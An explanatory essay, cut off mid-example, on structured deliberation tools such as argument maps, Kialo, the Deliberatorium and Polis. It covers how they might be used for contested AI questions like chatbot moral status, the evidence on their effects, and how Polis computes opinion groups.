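# Structured deliberation tools for contested questions in AI safety and ethics

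## What are structured deliberation tools, and what would count as success?

Structured deliberation tools are methods and online platforms that organise a group's discussion into a fixed format, such as a diagram of linked claims or a set of short statements that people vote on. People who set up these exercises usually want either participants to come to agree or everyone to see accurately where and why they disagree, and they often treat these two goals as one.

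One contested question is whether a chatbot could have moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Most people think a dog has it and a car does not.

In a comment thread, people write what they like and reply to whatever interests them. One comment in the discussion of *the stakes of ai moral status* on LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI risk often argue, first predicts that philosophy will make too little progress before society needs the answers. It then predicts that the subject will become politicised or that most people will ignore it, and goes on to discuss what people would concretely owe an AI system that did have moral status. A reader who accepts the first prediction but not the second has to write another comment to say so. After a few hundred comments, the best objection could be anywhere in the thread, and a newcomer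 cannot tell how many people hold each view, because a few persistent writers may have written most of the text.

An argument map would break the same material into single claims:

- A chatbot could have moral status.
  - For: anything that can suffer has moral status, whatever it is made of.
  - For: a chatbot could be able to suffer.
    - For: chatbots sometimes describe distress in detail.
      - Against: they learned such descriptions from human writing.
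    - Against: suffering requires a living body.

Each objection now sits under the claim it attacks, so someone who thinks the whole issue depends on bodies can go straight to that part of the diagram. But the diagram doesn't show how many people hold that view.

A platform such as Polis would instead show participants short statements, one at a time, and let them agree, disagree or pass. Here are four invented voters:

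| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's talk of pain is only imitation. | agree | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Only living things can suffer. | agree | pass | disagree | not shown |
| Developers should publish what they find when they test for signs of distress. | agree | agree | agree | agree |

Ana and Ben look like one camp and Carla and Dev like another, but all four want developers to publish. With thousands of voters, the same table would show how large each camp is, but not why anyone voted as they did.

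### The two families and their neighbours

*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) compares seven deliberation platforms and classes the argument-mapping ones as "dialectical" and Polis as "aggregative". An argument map is a diagram of claims, with links showing which claims support or attack which. Kialo, a website for debate and teaching, arranges claims as a tree of pros and cons. BCause, from the Open University in Britain, uses the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), in which participants raise an issue, propose positions on it, and attach arguments for and against each position. The planning theorists Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed IBIS in 1970 to support political and planning decisions.

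Opinion clustering groups participants by how similarly they voted on many statements. Polis is the best-known open-source platform for it. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) traces the first contributions to its code to 2012. The developers borrowed from the recommender systems behind dating apps and gig platforms, and from the "wiki survey", a questionnaire to which respondents can add their own items. Polis became better known after the Sunflower Movement, a student-led protest movement in Taiwan, adopted it in 2014 and 2015.

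Every Polis conversation has a convener, the person or body that sets it up, recruits participants and moderates. The convener writes seed statements before the conversation opens. Participants vote on these and can submit their own statements of up to 140 characters, which other people see immediately or after the convener approves them. Participants cannot reply to each other. The software groups people who voted alike and shows where the groups agree and disagree.

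The two families have different drawbacks. A required format, such as premise and conclusion, makes contributions easier to analyse, as Grossi (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, but it can also constrain the people who write them. Polis requires much less structure, since each statement stands alone. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that discussion built on separate statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind people's views. The two families overlap, however. BCause, for instance, also lets users signal agreement with a position.

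Some of the best evidence on structured discussion comes from neighbouring methods, such as the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin originated in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send balanced briefing materials to those who agree to take part, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts and politicians, and then answer the original survey again. Researchers usually also survey a control group that did not attend, since opinions can shift over the same weeks for unrelated reasons.

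Adversarial collaboration is a method for researchers who disagree. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered it after tiring of scholars talking past one another. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes steps in which the opponents pin down exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the matter, gather that evidence together and publish jointly, whoever turns out to be right. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed scholars who have tried the method, and stress in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that the studies must test competing predictions. Much of the work is finding a crux, a claim or future event that, if settled, would change a person's view of the main question. If the question is whether chatbots have moral status, "suffering requires a living body" may be a crux for Ana, but it isn't one for Ben if he would deny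 chatbots that status even after giving up the claim.

Language models can also draft statements for a group to endorse. The main example is the Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind that Tessler and colleagues describe. Each participant writes a short opinion. One model turns the opinions into candidate group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system then uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statement. Participants write criticisms, and the system drafts again. Unlike Polis, it works on the content of what people write.

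### Why AI questions are hard for these tools

Disputes about AI often mix facts and values. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes disagreements that facts cannot settle because people differ over which facts matter and how. Ana and Carla may both accept that a chatbot describes distress in detail, but Carla sees this as a reason to worry and Ana thinks it is irrelevant. A tool that records the claim as "agreed" would be accurate but would miss their disagreement about whether it matters. A convener also cannot simply sort the factual claims from the moral ones beforehand. As Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) point out in *The Ends of Deliberation*, people's values affect how they take in information, and the information they have affects which values come to the fore.

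People who disagree about these questions also get little feedback. Engineers who disagree about a bridge can test it under load. Consciousness, which many people think moral status depends on, is hard to define and impossible to measure directly, according to *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*. The observation that would most clearly settle a prediction of AI catastrophe would come too late to be useful. Participants therefore have to argue from indirect signs, and they often disagree about what those signs show.

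If experts agreed, their judgment could substitute for feedback, but they are split on AI consciousness, as the public is. This is a practical problem for deliberative polls in particular, because somebody has to write the balanced briefing and choose the experts who answer questions. When the field has no settled view, whoever makes those choices is taking a position in the dispute.

Speed also matters. Tessler and colleagues recount how the United States took 20 years to rewrite its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in many rounds of consultation, which produced a ten-variable formula that patient groups and medical practitioners praised. Most consultations are far quicker than this single medical case, but a statement such as "today's chatbots cannot plan ahead" could be out of date within a year. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential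 Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, blames public institutions, which he says lack the staff, procurement rules and legal frameworks to use existing tools, a problem that faster software would not fix.

### Three kinds of polarization

People often recommend these tools as a remedy for polarization. Smith, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement*, complain that researchers define polarization in so many ways that the term has become confusing. Three of those definitions matter here. Invented numbers help distinguish them, on a scale from −5 (certain that no chatbot could have moral status) to +5 (certain that one could).

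Opinion polarization is the distance between people's positions. If two camps' average positions move from −1 and +1 to −3 and +3, polarization rises from 2 points to 6.

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other side. Surveys often measure it with a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Suppose each camp rates its own members at 80, and its rating of the other camp falls from 60 to 30. The gap has grown from 20 points to 50, which can happen even if the camps' opinions stay at −1 and +1.

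Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking together. If four people start at 1, 1, 2 and 2 on a scale of extremity and end at 3, 3, 4 and 4, their average rises from 1.5 to 3.5, even with no opponent present. Smith and colleagues argue that this process can divide whole societies, because two groups that each become more extreme in their own direction end up further apart.

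A group's opinions can also become more alike without becoming more extreme. If four people start at −2, 0, 2 and 4 and all finish at 1, their average stays the same. In *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, Souma, Shibata and colleagues (2026) treat this "opinion homogenization" separately from group polarization and decline to call either good or bad in itself. They think what matters is whether people moved because they thought the issue through or because they gave in to the majority or a dominant voice, which can't be determined from before-and-after scores.

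### Four tests of success

The simplest test is whether participants' views converge, either on the underlying question or on what to do about it. Ana and Carla might move closer together on whether chatbots could have moral status. Or they might keep their views on that question but both support the rule that developers should publish their tests, Ana because she values honesty towards customers, and Carla because she wants to protect beings that may be suffering.

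Agreement of that second sort is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same policy for different and even incompatible reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989) that people in a society with many moral outlooks can still share one political conception of justice. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) think that deliberation may be able to find or build such agreement on how to treat AI systems while people still disagree about AI consciousness.

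Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, raise a serious objection to relying heavily on agreement between people who have different reasons. Their example is a standard one, religious toleration. A Christian may support it because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, and a follower of John Stuart Mill because ideas should compete freely. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that both reasons are liberal, and that few people other than liberals support toleration. They also cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who expects people who support toleration for different reasons to mean different things by it when a hard case arises. The publishing rule has the same weakness, because Ana and Carla agree on it only until a test gives an ambiguous result and somebody has to decide whether to switch the system off.

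Accurate mapping asks whether the output correctly shows what people think, how many think it and why. Grossi writes of a "fair representation" of the state of a deliberation, and points out that platforms have to estimate it from incomplete data because no participant can vote on everything. Niemeyer and Dryzek show what a simple tally would miss with an example from Australia, where citizens considered the future of a rough track through tropical rainforest. The group the researchers called Optimists put the local community first and wanted the road upgraded. Propitiatists put the environment first but also wanted the upgrade, because they believed a better road would reduce runoff. Preservationists also put the environment first, but wanted the road closed. A good map has to show both preferences and values, because counting only preferences would group the Propitiatists with the Optimists,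 and counting only values would group them with the Preservationists.

Niemeyer and Dryzek hope that discussion will also produce meta-consensus, which is agreement on what the disagreement is about and which positions are reasonable, without agreement on the answer. They divide it into three parts: people accept one another's values as legitimate, they accept disputed beliefs as credible, and they agree on the range of options. Two people might agree that the capacity to suffer is what counts, and that a thoughtful person could believe chatbots have it or that they don't, but still disagree about whether they do. Meta-consensus requires more than an accurate map of the disagreement, because a map can be accurate even when people consider each other's views absurd.

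A tool resists manipulation to the extent that people with a stake in the outcome can't shift it. A company might flood a vote with its own staff, or a convener might choose seed statements that make one side look foolish. Choices made in good faith also shape results. Gelauff notes that Polis's developers allowed it to report only two to five opinion groups. The test therefore has to cover results that depend on arbitrary settings as well as rigged ones.

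The last test is uptake, which means that a deliberation's result led to a traceable change in a decision, rule or product. Weinberg calls traceability critical to deliberative democracy and repeats a common criticism of public participation, that citizens make recommendations and then hear nothing. The test is demanding because the deliberation must have caused the change. If a ministry cites a consultation to support a law it had already drafted, it publicizes the consultation, but this doesn't count as uptake.

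A tool can do well on one of these tests and badly on another because they measure different things, and sometimes because success on one hinders success on another. A convener who wants a high level of agreement has an incentive to favour bland wording. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) warns that a statement with very wide approval may be one that everybody takes for granted, and so may lie outside the real debate. Automatic summaries can also hide disagreement. Weinberg imagines a health consultation in which people split over whether to put rural clinics or urban hospitals first, and the software reports broad support for "expanding healthcare infrastructure". That report would count as convergence even though it mapped the disagreement wrongly. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), which concerns debates among simulated AI agents, classes convergence as a failure when the purpose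 is to learn where different values lead. Conversely, a map of the moral-status dispute could be complete and fair but leave every reader as convinced as before.

A tool's resistance to manipulation is hard to judge before uptake, because hardly anyone will bother to rig a consultation that no one intends to act on. Finding no manipulation in low-stakes trials is therefore weak evidence that the tool would resist it once a regulator or an AI company had promised to follow the result.

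## How does an argument map work, and does it improve reasoning?

Argument maps come in several formats, which differ in the kinds of claim they recognise. This affects which disagreements a map can show.

### The main formats

BCause uses IBIS, a format that organises a discussion into issues, positions and arguments. For example, the issue might be "How should a developer treat this AI system?" and the positions might be "like any other software" and "spare it apparent distress when that requires little sacrifice". Anyone can add a further question, such as how to recognise distress, as a new issue with its own positions. IBIS suits decisions with several options because none of them is the default.

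A Kialo tree usually starts from a single thesis, and each pro or con can have pros and cons of its own. Newcomers can learn this structure quickly, but an objection that applies to several branches has to be repeated in each one.

Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the Deliberatorium, a web platform that adapts IBIS for large groups. *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007) presented the first version. Each post makes a single point, and its author chooses where on the map it belongs. *The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025) describes a later format with questions, answers, arguments and criteria for a good answer. Participants also rate the importance of questions, the quality of answers and the strength of arguments.

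In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a scheme for dividing a single argument into parts. The claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, the grounds are the facts behind it, and the warrant is the general rule that leads from the grounds to the claim. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably" shows how confident the speaker is, and a rebuttal names the exceptions. Ana and Carla, the invented voters, both accept that a chatbot describes distress in detail but draw different conclusions. In Toulmin's terms, they share the grounds and disagree about the warrant, which is something like "whatever describes distress in detail probably feels it".

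However, *GroundWork* (2026), a paper on a tool for building arguments with a language model, notes that source documents often leave warrants, assumptions and rebuttals unstated. Someone has to add them before a map can show that the disagreement is about them.

### Attacking a claim and attacking an inference

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished objections to a claim from objections to the step between two claims. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the argument that the lawn is wet, so it rained. "The lawn isn't wet" is a rebuttal, because it denies the premise. "The sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut, because it gives another explanation for the wet lawn, which therefore no longer shows that it rained.

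A small map on the moral status of an AI system could contain both:

- (1) This AI system has moral status.
  - (2) Supports 1: the system can suffer.
    - (3) Supports 2: the system reports distress before anyone asks how it feels.
      - (4) Rebuts 3: the logs show that users always asked first.
    - (5) Undercuts the step from 3 to 2: the system learned from human writing, which is full of complaints, so it would produce such reports whether or not it felt anything.

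Reading the logs could settle objection 4, but objection 5 would still stand even if they showed a thousand spontaneous reports. Answering it would take evidence that distinguishes feeling from imitation. Both objections remove only one reason for thinking that the system can suffer, and neither shows that it cannot.

Claim 2 also needs a partner, "anything that can suffer has moral status", because neither premise supports claim 1 alone. Argument theorists call such premises linked, and some mapping software groups them under one bracket. A plain pro-and-con tree has no separate place for linked premises or undercuts. Its users would have to put objection 5 under claim 3, as though it denied that the system made the reports, or under claim 2, as though it denied that the system can suffer. (Toulmin's "rebuttal", confusingly, is often closer to an undercut.)

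### Working out which arguments survive

Once a map has dozens of objections and replies, it is hard to tell by eye which arguments hold up. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to calculate this in 1995. Dung's abstract argumentation framework ignores the content of the arguments and represents only a set of arguments and which of them attack which others.

Here are four invented arguments, each of which attacks the one before it:

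- A: The system reports distress, so it can suffer and has moral status.
- B: The reports are no evidence, because the system learned to imitate human complaints.
- C: The reports are more than imitation, because they rise and fall with a signal inside the system.
- D: That signal only tracks how gloomy the conversation is.

The grounded extension is the most cautious set of arguments that a reader can accept. A reader finds it by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting whatever the accepted arguments attack, then accepting any argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeating until nothing changes. Nothing attacks D, so D is accepted. D attacks C, so C is rejected. C was the only attacker of B, so B is accepted, and B attacks A, so A is rejected. The grounded extension is {B, D}.

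In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends. S defends an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by some member of S. Applying F repeatedly from the empty set gives F(∅) = {D}, F({D}) = {B, D} and F({B, D}) = {B, D}. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, which here is {B, D}.

Now suppose someone finds that the signal also rises in cheerful conversations, so C and D attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) and the grounded extension are both empty. Two larger sets, {A, C} and {B, D}, can still defend themselves against every attack. Dung calls these preferred extensions. They correspond to two coherent sides, and the calculation gives no reason to choose between them.

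The verdict of an argument map can depend on where the mapper stops, even when the calculation is correct at each stage. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online exercise in mapping the debate over AI catastrophe, has a real example. It involves a premise analysed by the philosopher David Chalmers, that AI more capable than people would create AI more capable still. When the map contains only that premise and the objections to it, attacking each other on equal terms, there are two extensions. Adding Chalmers's replies to the objections leaves one extension, which includes the premise. Adding the "complexity brake", an objection to one of those replies, also leaves one extension, but without the premise. If the reply attacks the complexity brake in return, there are two extensions again.

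The formalism also omits much of what people argue about. It has no measure of strength, so a weak objection that nobody has answered defeats an argument just as a strong one does. The basic framework contains only attacks, so supporting arguments don't count. It also has no probabilities, so a reader who thinks D is 55% likely gets the same answer as one who is certain of it. AI risk researchers who want probabilities often build probability trees instead, and *Context and Theoretical Foundations* treats argument maps as a step between prose and such models.

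The framework also leaves out values. If an argument for publishing distress tests appeals to honesty and an objection appeals to trade secrets, which one wins depends on how the reader ranks those values. Later researchers have extended the framework to include values and support. But as Pirozelli and colleagues point out, these frameworks usually take the arguments and attacks as given, and formal rules alone can't determine whether a premise is plausible.

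### Do people who learn mapping reason better?

Most of the evidence comes from university courses in which students map arguments for a semester, often by turning a short text into a diagram. Researchers report the results as effect sizes, which for a before-and-after test are the average gain divided by the standard deviation of scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

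The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who helped develop mapping software and a teaching method at the University of Melbourne, reports some of the most favourable figures. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. The average gain was about 0.7, rising to 0.85 in the 15 studies of courses that centred on mapping. Van Gelder compares this with about 0.11 for simply spending a semester at college and 0.34 for college-level critical-thinking teaching in general. A later meta-analysis of critical-thinking teaching, covering primary-school pupils through to adults, found an average of 0.30, according to the TUM Clearinghouse (2023), which summarises education research.

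These comparisons are weaker than they look because the baselines come from different students who took different tests, and many of the 26 studies are unpublished. Van Gelder also acknowledged that nobody had yet run a randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without mapping.

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, compared 105 first-year students at Princeton University who took a 12-week seminar on mapping philosophy papers with 56 first-years who did not. Students were not randomly assigned, but the researchers tried especially to recruit controls who had wanted a place in the seminar and not got one. Both groups answered logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, at the start and end of term. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time and controls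 0.5 more, an effect size of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar students had started slightly lower, and adjusting for that reduced their advantage to 1.5 questions.

A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also marked essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a lecture course. The seminar essays were better by 0.87, but the interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48, because there were so few of them.

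The controls received no training in analysing arguments, so the study cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from that of small classes, weekly feedback and about five and a half hours of problem sets a week. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and had begun laboratory experiments comparing diagrams with matched prose. They also report that when students in other recent studies took both the LSAT questions and the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, the effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large. Most earlier mapping studies relied on the California test, so van Gelder's averages may be too high.

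Van Gelder explains weak results differently. In a 2006 blog post, *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, he complains that outsiders who test the Melbourne method keep leaving out a crucial ingredient, usually extensive practice or good feedback. He may well be right, but then much of the gain could come from practice and feedback rather than from the diagrams.

Later research has not resolved this. Of the 45 higher-education studies reviewed in *Charting the field* (2025), 34 were quasi-experiments, which lack proper random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies also measured such different things, from standard tests to course grades, that the reviewers found it hard to draw firm conclusions. It is reasonable to believe that an intensive course built around mapping improves students' reasoning, but there is much less reason to expect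 the same from using an argument map for ten minutes during a public consultation.

### Do groups that use maps do better?

A group of good reasoners can still decide badly, and a map might improve a group's decision by keeping a good objection from getting lost, without making any member a better reasoner. Classroom results are therefore weak evidence about how groups decide, even when the students work together. In another 2023 summary, the TUM Clearinghouse reports on a meta-analysis of computer programs for collaborative learning, covering 1,235 students. The programs improved argumentation skills by 0.39 but had no effect on knowledge of the subject.

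Klein, Spada and Paulson describe the most informative field test, held in Italy in 2012, in *From Shouting Matches to Argument Maps*. 640 supporters of the centre-left Democratic Party signed up to discuss electoral reform for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 160, two using the Deliberatorium and two using an ordinary forum that looked similar.

| | Deliberatorium | Forum |
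|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 78 | 290 |
| Arguments per idea | more than twice the forum's | – |
| Average logins per user | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Moderators' time during the discussion | 42 hours | 3 hours |
| Which platform users found easier | – | the forum |

Repetition may explain part of the difference in ideas, since the map was meant to show each idea only once. Map users also rated other people's posts more often and wrote fewer arguments for their own ideas. Even so, *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) reports that forum users thought they had collaborated better. Only 95 of the 640 people answered the final survey, so these opinions may not be typical.

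*The medium is the message* (Klein and Majdoubi, 2024) reports a later randomised trial that compared the tone of discussion in a forum and in the Deliberatorium. More than 400 people in each condition, almost all in Britain, discussed eight newspaper articles without moderation. Google software scored each post from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The average was 0.19 in the forum and 0.14 in the Deliberatorium, and posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum.

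Klein attributes the difference to forum users competing for attention as new comments pile up, since extreme comments attract it. On a map, a point stays next to others on the same topic however mildly its author words it. This explanation is plausible, but the scoring software makes mistakes. It gave 4 out of 100 to a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert" and 76 to a sympathetic comment that repeated someone else's insult. Posts on a map may also score lower partly because the format encourages short, impersonal claims.

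These trials measured activity, tone and satisfaction, but not whether map users reached better decisions, which has hardly been studied. In *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (2012), Klein, Spada and Calabretta called the Italian project one of very few evaluations of large-scale argument mapping, and believed it was the first to include a systematic comparison with a forum. The Italian participants also belonged to the same political camp, whereas people who disagree about whether an AI system can suffer may start much further apart.

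### Why maps are hard to run

Sorting claims takes skill. Van Gelder says that even philosophers can find it surprisingly difficult to map the argument in a short text, and that teachers who can give good feedback are scarce. In Italy, ten graduate students, many with mapping experience, checked each post on the Deliberatorium before others could see it. They moved misplaced posts, corrected "pro" and "con" labels and wrote to authors whose posts were unclear. Most of the extra work came in the first week, while people were learning the format.

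When the time needed to produce a map is included, the Deliberatorium took less moderator time than the forum. Moderators spent 42 hours on the Deliberatorium and 163 on the forum, including 160 hours turning the forum discussion into a map. A convener who only wants a list of suggestions can save most of the moderation time by using a forum, which took 3 hours to moderate without the map.

Whoever places a claim on an argument map influences how others read it. *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), a case study in the online collection Participedia, warns that moderators' own views could lead them to put a post where its author did not intend. Authors in the trial could reject changes, and none complained, but a misplaced objection is easy to miss on a large map.

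Duplicates are a related problem. "It only copies us" and "its words come from its training data" may be the same objection, or the second may be a more careful version that deserves its own reply. Klein says software that compares the meaning of texts can now find most duplicates. A person still has to decide whether the difference between two near-duplicates matters.

Participation is another weak point, even when a trial goes well. Of the 640 people who enrolled in Italy, 373 logged in at least once and 194 posted anything. Klein and his co-authors consider this high for an online forum, where perhaps one user in a hundred starts a post. But the topic was in the news, and the participants were volunteers from a political party's online community. Klein reports that thousands of people have used the Deliberatorium since 2007, at organisations including Intel and a US federal land agency,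 but that is a small number for a web platform nearly twenty years old.

People also have to read a map to benefit from it. Iandoli and colleagues found that the Deliberatorium encouraged people to view other users' posts, which is promising, but that map had only 78 ideas. *Enabling Large-Scale Deliberation Using Attention-Mediation Metrics* treats attention as a central problem for large maps, because participants need help finding where they can contribute most usefully. Nobody knows how many participants a map can have before they can no longer find the branch they care about.

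### Maps drawn by language models

Language models could do much of the work of finding the claims in a text and identifying how they relate, a task researchers call argument mining. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes earlier work in which models turned meeting transcripts into simple IBIS maps for BCause, and other work that built an IBIS-style tree from Polis comments. People could then talk or write as they normally do and get a map afterwards.

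Pirozelli and colleagues measured how accurately a language model can map arguments. Their system prompts the model to list the claims in a text, pick out the main conclusion, find the claims that support or attack it, and then repeat the search for each of those claims. Optional steps add unstated premises and identify undercuts. On 42 short textbook arguments, averaging about 330 characters, the system found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. It got 80.6% of the links between claims right, counting only arguments in which at least two of its claims matched the textbook's. Two annotators rated the maps for completeness and faithfulness to the text, with averages above 2.9 out of 3.

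The results were far worse on longer texts. On a standard collection of student essays, the system's F1 score for finding links, which penalises both missed and invented links, was 0.41 out of 100. An older system from 2022 scored 55.7. The marking was strict, because a claim counted only if the model selected exactly the same words as the human annotators, and any mismatch also made every link to that claim count as wrong. But even when the researchers supplied the correct claims, its score on the essays rose only to 22.9. On short medical abstracts, the new system scored 51.5 with the same help, while the older one scored 39.7 without it.

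These tests used OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Still, if one link in five is wrong, a map with 50 links contains about ten mistakes, and a participant who finds an objection under the wrong claim has good reason to distrust the rest. The system's output also varied considerably between runs on the same text, so two conveners could publish different maps of the same transcript.

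Unstated premises need care on contested questions. Suppose someone writes that a chatbot learned to describe pain from human writing, so its reports of pain prove nothing. A model mapping this argument might add the missing premise "learned behaviour is never evidence of feeling". The writer could reasonably reject that, since children also learn the word "pain" from other people. A convener who publishes the map without asking the writer may attribute to them a view they do not hold, and other participants may spend time refuting it.

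## How does Polis turn votes into opinion groups?

Polis calculates opinion groups using only people's votes, not the wording of the statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) point out in *Polis* that the method would work just as well if people voted on pictures or recordings. It therefore doesn't need a moderator to categorize claims or a language model to infer missing premises. But the software fills in many votes that nobody cast, and it always looks for at least two groups, however much people agree.

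Small and colleagues, who include the platform's developers, illustrate the process with a 2015 conversation about Uber in Taiwan. Facilitators from vTaiwan, a public consultation process, invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public, partly through Facebook advertisements. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. The facilitators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the analysis left out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes. That left 98 statements and 1,238 people.

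### From votes to a table

Polis stores the votes in a table, or matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. For the four invented voters on chatbots, the table looks like this:

| | Talk of pain is only imitation | Only living things can suffer | Developers should publish their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
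| Ana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Carla | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Dev | −1 | not shown | +1 |

Most cells in real vote tables are empty. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 128 statements, but the median number of votes per participant was about 33. In the Polis datasets in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, people had voted in a median of 15.5% of the cells (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026, *The Structure of Bridging*).

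The next step needs a full table, so Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes in that column. The average of Ana's, Ben's and Carla's votes on living things is 0, so Dev gets a 0, the same number Ben got for passing. If 80 people agree with a statement and 20 disagree, everyone who has not voted on it gets +0.6.

Grossi calls this crude and also objects on democratic grounds, because the software attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Better predictions would not remove the second objection. Remesh, a similar commercial platform, predicts missing votes with a language model and other statistical methods, but its users haven't agreed to those predictions either. Polis's averages at least don't push anyone towards one side. Polis then subtracts each column's average, which turns every filled gap into a zero and leaves people with few votes near the middle.

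Polis also automatically records an agree vote for anyone who submits a statement. Gelauff used participants' other votes to predict what they thought of about 7,000 statements they had submitted, and predicted that they disagreed with 18.5% of them. These predictions are rough, but a participant could easily submit a view they reject to see how others vote on it.

### From the table to a map

With 98 statements, each person has 98 numbers, too many to plot on a screen. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces them to two, which give the person's position on a map. The horizontal axis is the weighted combination of statements on which participants differ most, and the vertical axis is the combination that captures the most remaining difference. Together, the axes define the plane that minimises Σ‖x − x′‖², where x is a participant's original position and x′ is their position on the plane.

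Each of the four invented voters has a horizontal position equal to 0.85 times their vote on imitation plus 0.53 times their vote on living things. Ana is at 0.85 + 0.53 = 1.38, Ben at 0.85, Dev at −0.85 and Carla at −1.38. The statement about publishing tests has a weight of zero because everyone agreed with it.

Unanimous statements never affect the map. If people agreed on 95 of 98 statements, Polis would place them using only their votes on the other three. This wouldn't make the groups look any less distinct, because the steps that follow give the same result whatever the scale of the map.

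Polis then moves people with few votes away from the middle. It multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Dev voted on two of three, so Dev's position becomes −0.85 × √(3/2), or about −1.04. Someone who voted on 20 of 128 statements would end up about 2.5 times as far from the middle. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". They also disclosed a bug that weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations by counting removed statements as votes.

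In the Uber conversation, the horizontal axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22% of the variation in votes. The vertical axis seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2%. The map left out the remaining variation, nearly 72%. Some of that is noise, but Polis forms its groups from positions on the map, so a real disagreement that doesn't show up on either axis can't produce a group.

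Grossi also notes that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data like Polis votes. One alternative is DW-NOMINATE, which starts from a model of yes-or-no choices. Political scientists use it to place legislators on a map, and Small and colleagues compare Polis to it.

### From the map to groups

K-means clustering divides the people on the map into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k centre points and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. This aims to minimise the total squared distance between people and their group's centre. With k = 2, Ana and Ben form one group and Carla and Dev the other.

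Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly so that it has less data to send to people's screens. It then tries combining these into two, three, four and five groups and compares the results using the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well each person fits their group. If a is a person's average distance from members of their own group and b is their average distance from members of the nearest other group, their silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. Someone who averages 1 unit from their own group and 4 units from the next scores (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Polis chooses the number of groups with the highest average silhouette. It switches to a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row, so that the display doesn't keep changing between, say, two and three groups as votes arrive.

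Polis doesn't try a single group, and the silhouette couldn't be calculated for one because there would be no other group to compare it with. If participants were spread evenly along a line from one extreme to the other, k-means with k = 2 would cut the line in the middle. The halves would have a respectable average silhouette of about 0.6 out of a possible 1, even though people just on either side of the cut would agree about almost everything.

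The Uber participants came out as two groups, one for Uber and similar apps and one against.

### Which statements describe a group, and which unite them

A Polis report lists the statements that best distinguish each group. To choose them, Polis estimates how likely a group's members are to agree with a statement as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), where passes count as votes. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and keep the first few votes from moving it to 0% or 100%. Polis then divides the group's estimate by the estimate for everyone else, and also considers whether the difference could be due to chance. In Taiwan, statements about public safety and unfair competition with taxis distinguished Uber's opponents, and statements about better service distinguished its supporters.

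To find common ground, Polis multiplies the groups' estimates together. Small and colleagues call the result "group-aware consensus", and the current documentation calls it group-informed consensus:

score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2)

Suppose two statements each win 49 of 70 votes, from a group of 50 people and a group of 20:

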